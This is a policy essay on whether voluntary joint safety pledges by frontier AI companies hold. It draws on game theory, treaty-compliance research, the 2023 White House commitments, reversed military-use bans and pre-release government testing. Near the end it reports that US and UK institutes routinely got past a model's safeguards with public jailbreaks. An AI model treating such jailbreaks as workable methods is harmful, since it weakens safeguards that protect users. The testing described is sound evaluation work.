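# Voluntary joint safety commitments by frontier AI companies: do they hold like law or lapse like company policy?

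## What joint pledges can show about why restrictions hold

A voluntary joint safety commitment is a public promise that several AI companies make together, usually to a government, about how they will develop, test or release their models. Breaking it carries no legal penalty. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers have made several such promises, including to the White House in 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

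Governments have some reason to like voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways to reach a goal and can align practice across countries with different legal systems. They also warn that a company may stay out, claim to take part but do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways outsiders can't check.

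People who want AI developers to hold back from a dangerous practice disagree about what that would require. Some think each company mainly fears falling behind its rivals, so an agreement among the leading companies would be enough. Others think companies will break any agreement that becomes expensive unless a law punishes them for it. Joint pledges are agreements with no legal penalty for breaking them, so their record is a partial test of both views.

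### Three kinds of restriction

A unilateral default is a restriction that one company adopts and can drop on its own, such as a ban on military customers in its terms of use. A joint pledge is a public promise by several companies that they face no legal penalty for breaking. A binding rule is a legal requirement that an authority can enforce with penalties, as in the European Union's AI Act.

Some commitments are partly joint and partly unilateral. At Seoul, for example, companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it alone, so much of the content is effectively a unilateral default.

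A restriction may hold for at least six reasons, and several usually operate at once. With coordination, each company holds back because it expects its rivals to do the same. Precise wording leaves less room to reinterpret a promise. Verification by someone other than the company exposes breaches, and penalties deter them. A company may also keep a restriction simply because it gives up little by doing so, or because it expects a law to follow if voluntary measures fail.

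### A two-company example

An example from game theory helps show how they differ. Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that may be dangerous. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold its model back for more safety work or release it now. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered.

| | B holds back | B releases |
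|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore release and get 1 each, although both would have preferred that they both hold back and get 3 each.

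If the two companies publicly promise each other to hold back, the four payoffs in the table stay the same. A company that believes its rival's promise still has a reason to release and get 4, and a company that doubts the promise has a reason to release and avoid 0. The promise could matter here only if breaking it did some harm to the company, such as losing the trust of customers or staff, which would act like a small fine.

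A real fine can change the choice. Let *p* be the chance that an authority detects a release and *F* the size of the fine. If the rival holds back, a company can expect 4 − *pF* from releasing and 3 from holding back. If the rival releases, it can expect 1 − *pF* from releasing and 0 from holding back. In both cases, holding back is better when *pF* is greater than 1. With a fine of 5, a one-in-ten chance of detection makes *pF* 0.5, which is too low, while a three-in-ten chance makes it 1.5, which is enough. Because *p* and *F* are multiplied, a heavy fine has no effect if nobody can detect the release, and in this example perfect detection has no effect if no fine follows.

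Companies can also have reason to hold back without an authority. Suppose the lone releaser gets only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a model that skipped its safety tests, and the other numbers stay the same. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by releasing, so A prefers to hold back. The same is true for B, so both holding back is stable because neither company gains by switching alone. Both releasing is also stable, since a company that holds back alone still gets 0.

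Which of these two outcomes arises depends on what each company expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to A and releasing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A believable pledge can raise each company's estimate of *q* above one half, which is enough to make both hold back without a fine. Much of the argument over joint pledges is about which of the two games the companies are playing, and outsiders cannot observe the payoffs directly.

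If the companies face the first version of the choice repeatedly, A can have a reason to keep the pledge, because B can answer a breach with releases of its own from then on. By breaching, A gains 1 once, when it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. A therefore does better by keeping the pledge if it values each round at more than a third of the round before. A competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if its rivals do not apply it, puts this kind of threat in writing. But the threat works only if rivals notice the breach and still have something to withhold afterwards, so it may fail if a single release can secure a lasting lead.

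The size of the threatened punishment also limits how much an agreement can require. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) modeled two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, each state had to threaten two periods of retaliation. Permanent retaliation, the heaviest punishment available, could sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. On their account, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it stood to gain from the violation, but the punishment need not match the harm to the other side.

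### Compliance and effect

That model belongs to an older debate about treaties, which centers on the distinction between compliance and effect. The same distinction applies to AI companies. Compliance is conduct that matches what a party promised, whatever the reason. Effect is the change in conduct that the promise caused. A company that promises to keep doing what it already does will comply perfectly, but the promise will have no effect. A company that falls short of an ambitious promise may still behave much better than it would have without the promise.

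Researchers in the early 1990s had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accepted this finding but disputed the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that ask for small departures from what they would have done anyway. They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by three quarters and a neighbouring district has not, but their orchestras make about equally few errors. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

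Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth, the distance between what it requires and what states would have done without it. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the protocol largely formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. Where agreements became deeper over time, as in world trade and European integration, enforcement also increased.

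In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) take the opposing view that deliberate breach is infrequent. They argue that most apparent breaches occur because treaty language is ambiguous, some states lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or large social or economic changes take time. For example, four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the chemicals it controls. The great majority of the others were developing countries, and most of them could not report without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

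Chayes and Chayes also think that making a commitment changes the later decision about whether to keep it, because other parties come to expect compliance and act on that expectation. The second version of the two-company example works this way. They also defend modest beginnings, and a shallow pledge may be worth having if it leads to a deeper one. The ozone agreements, for example, started in 1985 with a duty to cooperate on research, moved to a 50 percent cut in 1987, and aimed at a complete phase-out by 1990.

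They acknowledge some limits to their case. They say the general level of compliance with treaties cannot be proved empirically, so the tendency to comply is a working assumption, not a result. They also concede that a treaty can fail even when its parties comply. The parties to the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Downs and colleagues admit that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In the example, such changes lower the gain from releasing alone.

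Oil tanker regulation is a useful case because the rule changed while the industry stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. It had little success, with discharges running from three to over thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Both schools can cite this result as support. The new rule was clearer and far easier to check, but ports could also bar or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Because easier verification and penalties were introduced together, the case does not show how well visible equipment would have worked alone.

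The treaty debate's point about ambiguity clearly applies to AI companies, since Wang and colleagues found the wording of the 2023 commitments often vague. Incapacity is a weaker excuse when some of the richest companies in the world fail to publish a document than when they fail at a technical task that nobody has fully solved. The argument about selection may apply even more strongly to companies than to states, because companies can decline to sign and can bargain over the text. This is partly why Wang and colleagues ask for reports after each pledge, to find out whether companies acted differently than they would have without it.

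### What happens to restrictions that companies adopt alone

Judging whether joint pledges do better or worse requires some idea of how restrictions fare without them. Two examples give a rough baseline.

Keeping advanced AI off the internet was barely a restriction at all. Early writers on the subject often assumed that developers would isolate a powerful system this way, and in the 2000s and early 2010s they debated whether such a "boxed" system might still persuade its operators to let it out. But OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the web through plugins in March 2023, and agents that browse and act online have since become ordinary products. No group of companies had ever agreed to keep its models offline, so nobody broke a promise. The episode is evidence only that outsiders' expectations of caution did not bind anyone once a connected product was worth more than an isolated one.

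Bans on military use are a better test, because companies had written them down. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the military ban without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), but kept a narrower rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said the rewrite was meant to clarify the policy and allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

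Meta followed in November 2024. Its terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, had forbidden military use, but Meta then gave permission to US agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors*, 2024). In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In an accompanying blog post, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

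After the changes, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, records a $200 million Pentagon contract for OpenAI in June 2025 and reports of a deal for Google's Gemini models on classified networks in May 2026. Three companies had relaxed written restrictions within about thirteen months, and none needed anyone else's consent.

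The dates are equally consistent with each departure having made the next one easier and with all of the departures having a common cause. Military demand for AI was rising for all of the companies at once, and the reasons that OpenAI and Google gave were about national security, not each other. The bans show that a unilateral default is easy to drop, but not that a joint ban would have lasted.

Anthropic's conduct complicates the baseline. It had sought defence work since 2024, and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that reversed earlier bans. But it kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use. Two days later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered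 commanders to remove its products within 180 days. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

So a unilateral default, at least a narrow one, can survive a heavy penalty for at least some months. The episode resembles the case in the table where one company holds back alone, although OpenAI did not give up all limits. After public criticism, it added wording against domestic surveillance to its agreement. The penalty was also unusual because a government, the usual recipient of joint pledges, punished a company for keeping a restriction.

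### Five tests and the predictions

A count of promises kept would mix easy promises with hard ones. Five tests, the same for every pledge, give a fuller picture.

1. Done on time. Did the companies do what they promised by the date they gave, or within a reasonable period if they gave none?
2. Done when costly. Did they still do it when it meant delaying a release, losing a contract or giving rivals an advantage?
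3. Wording kept. Did the promise keep its terms, or did a company soften them before they would have applied? OpenAI never had to break its military ban, because it deleted the ban first.
4. Breach answered. Did anyone respond to a breach in a way that mattered to the company? The response need not be a legal one. The United States tied progress on new arms agreements to a Soviet radar that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and after some years the Soviet Union agreed to remove it.
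5. Conduct changed. Did the companies act differently from how they would have acted without the pledge?

The fifth test, whether a pledge had any effect, is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the state of affairs at signing and the trend before it. AI companies that signed can also be compared with developers that did not, though the signers may have been more careful to begin with.

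Each of the six explanations leads one to expect a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Joint pledges outlast unilateral defaults of similar cost, and weaken when an important rival stays out | Companies drop a costly pledge while their main rivals still keep it |
| Precise wording | Specific, dated promises hold better than vague ones of similar cost | Companies miss or rewrite specific promises just as often |
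| Verification | Promises that outsiders can check hold even without a penalty | Outsiders expose a breach and the company carries on |
| Penalties | Costly promises lapse until a law attaches a penalty to the same conduct | A costly promise holds for years with no penalty in prospect |
| Low cost | Cheap promises hold and costly ones lapse, however many companies sign | Companies keep a promise that costs them a release or a large contract |
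| Threat of regulation | Compliance improves when a law looks likely and slips when it does not | Conduct stays the same as the prospect of a law comes and goes |

Several of these predictions overlap. Timely compliance with an easy promise fits almost every row, so the second test is more informative than the first. Demanding voluntary promises should lapse whether promises hold because of penalties or because they are easy to keep, and only the arrival of a law can distinguish between these two explanations. The effect of precise wording is hard to isolate because companies may accept exact terms mainly for things they already do. Precise promises would then hold better even if the precision contributed nothing.

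The threat of regulation is especially easy to miss because it can work without officials acting. Chayes and Chayes describe how Japanese steel producers agreed to limit their sales to the United States under the Nixon administration. The arrangement was voluntary in form, but the producers may well have expected Washington to impose a quota if they refused. A joint pledge that AI companies keep under similar expectations would look like a success for voluntary agreement. How they treat the pledge after the prospect of a law has faded would be better evidence of why it held.

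## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, the first large joint pledge by AI companies. In the accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation.

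Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the promises "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

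### What the companies promised

The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In shortened form, the companies promised the following.

1. Red-teaming. Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find flaws and dangerous abilities. They should pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication, and social harms such as bias.
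2. Information sharing. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing safety standards.
3. Model weights. Protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and from disloyal staff.
4. Outside reports. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, or include AI systems in existing programs that pay people for finding bugs.
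5. Labeling. Develop watermarks or records of origin so that people can recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Public reports. Publish the capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results of each significant new model.
7. Research on risks to society, including bias, loss of privacy and harm to children.
8. Social benefit. Support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

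Some of these commitments are to definite acts, such as publishing a report with each major model. Others are hard to break, because companies agreed only to "work toward" information sharing and committed "generally" to protecting children. None of the commitments has a deadline, whereas the White House accord of September 2026 set deadlines. Wang and colleagues point out that no one created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

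No company promised to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release. It also leaves out how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model's weights, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other signatories. Under the eight commitments, a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway. The companies therefore agreed to do some work before a release, but not to make the sacrifice in the two-company example.

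### Which models the promises covered

The July text narrowed the promises further by applying commitments that mentioned particular models only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4. These commitments therefore covered none of the products the companies had on the market when they signed.

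The word "current" could also mean either the frontier as of July 2023 or the frontier at the time of each release. Under the first reading, nearly every later flagship model would be covered as the technology improved. Under the second, only a model that beat all others would be covered, so a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to report.

The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), largely solved this problem. It applied the promises to any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced, so Cohere's next flagship was covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4. Smaller and cheaper versions were still not covered. The new text also gave companies more leeway by recognizing that their responsibilities differ with their roles, and by making red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and to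 the companies' contracts.

Both versions contain a clause saying the companies "intend" their promises to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The clause does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide whether the issues are substantially the same. If companies keep pledges because they expect a law, their reason for keeping them weakens as a law becomes less likely, which is also when the promises would have to last longest.

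### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check on the pledge. They turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and counted only what they could find by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

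Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They describe the initial rate as substantial agreement, but two people scoring at random on a yes-or-no scale would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 77 percent and Microsoft at 73 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent). Different versions of the paper and its abstract give the average as 52, 53 or 54 percent. The detailed scores total 256 of 480 points, or 53.3 percent.

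| Commitment | Points earned by all companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Model weights | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Outside reports | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Labeling | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reports | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Social benefit | 17 of 48 | 35% |

The average score for protecting model weights is 23 percent in the paper's detailed scores, with 10 companies on zero, but 17 percent in its abstract, with 11 on zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed scores but none in the abstract. Protecting weights has the lowest score in both.

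The commitment on outside reports has two indicators. The first is whether a company set up a bounty, contest or prize for people who find weaknesses in its AI. Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI earned that point. The second is whether a company included AI systems in a bug bounty program it already had. Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI earned that point. In total, the companies earned 11 of a possible 32 points, or 34 percent.

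But the companies had promised to do one *or* the other. Adobe kept its promise by adding Firefly, its image generator, to its existing program, yet it received half marks. If either route is enough, eight of the 16 companies (50 percent) kept the promise.

A stricter reading lowers the figure again. For Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review published a year after the pledge, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models altogether. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All four companies received at least one point in the later scoring. They may have widened their programs by then, but the wording was loose enough for a bounty program with large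 exclusions to pass.

### How far to trust the scores

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company could score zero even if it did everything it promised. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters most for model weight security, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. A low score there shows that companies disclosed little, and leaves their actual security largely unknown.

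The commitment on public reports largely avoids the problem, because publication is what the companies promised. A company that published nothing about a model in scope broke the commitment. The average score was 64 percent, but scores differed widely between two kinds of information. Companies earned 55 of 64 points (86 percent) on the four indicators covering a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and unsuitable uses, which customers would want to know anyway. They earned 17 of 48 points (35 percent) on the three covering safety evaluations, risks to society and the results of adversarial testing.

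All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues say the market clearly rewards, but only five reported safety evaluations. This is some of the best evidence in the study for the view that companies keep the promises that require little of them. Effort may not be the whole reason, since several signatories did not build frontier models and may have had few dangerous capabilities to test for. Among the six highest-scoring companies, all large model developers, the gap is smaller, at 92 percent against 67.

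Some promises did not fit the companies that made them, and the scoring treated this inconsistently. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, but all eight received full marks for labeling such content. Wang and colleagues state that they awarded Anthropic's points by default. Leaving out the eight companies' 32 labeling points lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. Yet companies that largely do not develop models could score zero for failing to show how they protect model weights. The researchers themselves criticize the White House for giving much the same list to companies with very different businesses.

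The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A more serious problem than any of these is the lack of a score from before July 2023. Without one, nobody can subtract what the companies were already doing. The researchers even ran automated searches for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed, so a practice that predated the commitments could earn a point for compliance. The study can therefore measure compliance that is visible to outsiders, but not whether the commitments caused it.

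### Why the members of the Frontier Model Forum score highest

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety practices and shares information about risks among its members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By the end of that year, the Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

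A little of this gap is circular, because Forum membership itself earned points. Two of the indicators cover whether a company shares information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. Membership was enough to earn both points, and all six members have them, while the ten other companies earned only 4 of the 20 points available to them. Without these two indicators, the averages are 73 and 42 percent, which narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

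Wang and colleagues also report that early signatories scored higher, with 69 percent for the July 2023 group and 45 percent for the September group. This is nearly the same finding again, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection, which signed early but stayed outside the Forum, scored 37 percent. This is only weak evidence that the Forum mattered more than signing early, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

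Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Apple and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic, yet Apple scored 13 percent and Nvidia 50 percent, while Anthropic scored 80 percent. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study, but Nvidia had more than fifteen. The scores track the type of business more closely. The Forum's members all develop large general-purpose models, and the gap between them and the other companies is especially wide on promises about such models. On red-teaming, members earned 67 percent of the points and the other companies earned 17 percent.

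Prior practice probably also explains much of the difference. OpenAI had asked outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. When the White House announced the commitments, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that the companies might already be following most of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices matched the commitments better, since both the July and September groups had at least 15 months to act and publish. The Forum's four founders were also the four companies whose chief executives the White House had invited to discuss AI risks in May 2023, so they already stood out as a group before the pledge.

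Coordination may still have helped. The Forum has published technical reports that are partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. A joint pledge to a government may also have made cooperation easier, which no company could have done alone. Ee and O'Brien note that researchers had worried that antitrust law might stop rivals from working together on safety, and White House support for information sharing could ease that fear.

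But exchanging safety methods, such as a test for dangerous capabilities, can benefit every member and leave none tempted to cheat. The two-company example calls for a different kind of coordination, so the Forum's high scores are weak evidence about whether its members would delay a valuable model together.

Joining dates offer a partial test. The four founders averaged 78 percent, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for about seven months, each scored 67 percent. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct over time, or the more careful companies may have founded it. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined in May 2024 would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

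### What the companies said had changed after a year

For the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about the commitments, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies could point to red-teaming, watermarks and investment in safety research, but had less to show on information sharing, outside reports and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a short summary of the same article, describes welcome progress "with big caveats" and adds that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

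In their replies, companies listed what they had done since July 2023, but this does not show that they acted because of the pledge. Some also overstated what they had done. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as information sharing, although public reporting was a separate commitment. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty program without stating that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave neither company points for these claims, though Meta earned its information-sharing points in other ways.

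Transformer found at least one clear case of companies falling short of a specific commitment. The companies had agreed to give significant attention to whether a model could copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for self-replication, but pointed to its tests of autonomous hacking, which it described as a possible precursor. In the later scoring, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering all the listed risks. Self-replication was one of the more precise items in the text, so precise wording did not secure compliance here. Public exposure also did little to enforce the commitment, since neither company suffered any apparent consequence.

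The review also describes the closest case to a test of whether a company would keep its pledge when doing so could delay a launch. Citing the Washington Post, it reports that OpenAI rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. OpenAI still has full marks for red-teaming because its documents show that testing took place, and the pledge set no minimum length or standard of thoroughness. OpenAI could therefore cut testing short to meet a launch date and still comply with the pledge's wording.

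The companies continued to support the commitments publicly. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, called them a foundation for work with policymakers and governments. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (November 2024) reported that companies were telling the government and the public that they were working to fulfill the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning US lawmakers.

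### After the change of administration in 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the commitments, was the main government action to follow them. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Nobody rescinded the commitments themselves, as Wang and colleagues note, and they still applied under their own terms. But the administration that had received them had left office, along with the officials who had said they would "continue to remind" the companies of their responsibilities.

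Because the pledge required no regular reports, a company could let it lapse without withdrawing from it. Anthropic's conduct shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether that has happened. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor them.

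Anthropic seems to have kept up much of what it promised. On its voluntary commitments page, updated in July 2026, it describes red-teaming by staff and outsiders, testing by US and British government institutes, bug bounties, and information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. It also cites later pledges alongside these practices, including the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. At Anthropic, the practices have continued since the administration that asked for them left office, but several promises now cover the same conduct. Anthropic has also written a separate safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, so some of the work no longer depends on a promise.

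The other signatories have no comparable before-and-after record. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office, so their scores come almost entirely from a period when the White House was promising regulation. Scoring the companies again on the same 30 indicators could at least show whether compliance fell after the prospect of regulation faded.

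## Promises to let governments test models before release

Under the White House commitments, companies tested their own models and chose which outside experts would help. In November 2023 governments asked to test models themselves before release. Since then the pressure on companies to allow this has ranged from a summit statement to an order that shut down a product, so their conduct can be compared at each stage.

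In June 2023, shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. It was unclear what the companies had agreed to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

### The Bletchley Park statement

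Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The written promise on testing is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's two-page summary of the closing session. It lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before but is not on this list.

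The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that tests should take place before and after release. They did not settle which models this covered, how long testers would have them before release, whether testers could study a model with its safeguards removed, or what would happen if a model did poorly in a test.

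The text also tied governments' role in external testing to models "developed within their countries". The American companies, which made up most of those listed, could therefore endorse the whole statement and still think Britain had no special claim to test their models, although the statement preserved other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) made the promise sound much firmer than it was in the written statement. He announced a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the access that Britain already had. The UK government's press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, also describes the outcome as an agreed plan.

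### Missed access in spring 2024

About six months later, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the new UK AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. According to a summary of the article in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given access, while London-based Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute any time to test it.

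Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which version of the promise is meant. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had ever made a firm commitment, and one suspected that the reports were based only on the vague summit statement. Another replied that the companies had not denied making an agreement when journalists asked, and concluded that they had probably violated the spirit of an informal one.

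Sources disagreed about which companies had promised access. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also reported that three of four major developers had failed to provide the access requested. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to provide it, while the newsletter's four included Meta but not Microsoft.

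The UK institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) gave a more positive account in May 2024. In its *Fourth progress report*, the chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. This is consistent with the press reports. The institute was also very new. The responsible government department employed a single AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had just over 30 technical researchers by the following May. Chayes and Chayes would call this a problem of capacity, but it does not explain the objections about trade secrets, delay and jurisdiction.

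Where companies did allow testing, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators could usually only send prompts to a model and read the answers, without seeing its training data. A company could also change the model between the test and the release. The UK government's testing institute had no legal power to block a release, whatever it found.

### Agreements with single companies

Access improved over the following months. In June 2024 the UK institute tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

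On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute, each memorandum set up access to the company's major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. But they were more specific than the Bletchley statement, because each named one company and one agency and covered a recurring event, the release of a major new model. The announcement did not define a "major" model or set a minimum time for testing.

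The first joint American and British test under these arrangements covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards. The two institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a summary four weeks after it.

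On most of the reported tests of ability, the new model scored close to existing ones. For example, it solved 32.5 percent of the US institute's hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Publicly available jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards on the version that the US institute tested, and the UK institute could also routinely circumvent the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, which broke no promise, since it had agreed only to let the institutes test. The institutes noted that other models had similar weaknesses, so the result gave Anthropic little reason to hold back alone.

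The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before deployment as well, and the UK AI Security Institute announced that evaluation in December 2024.

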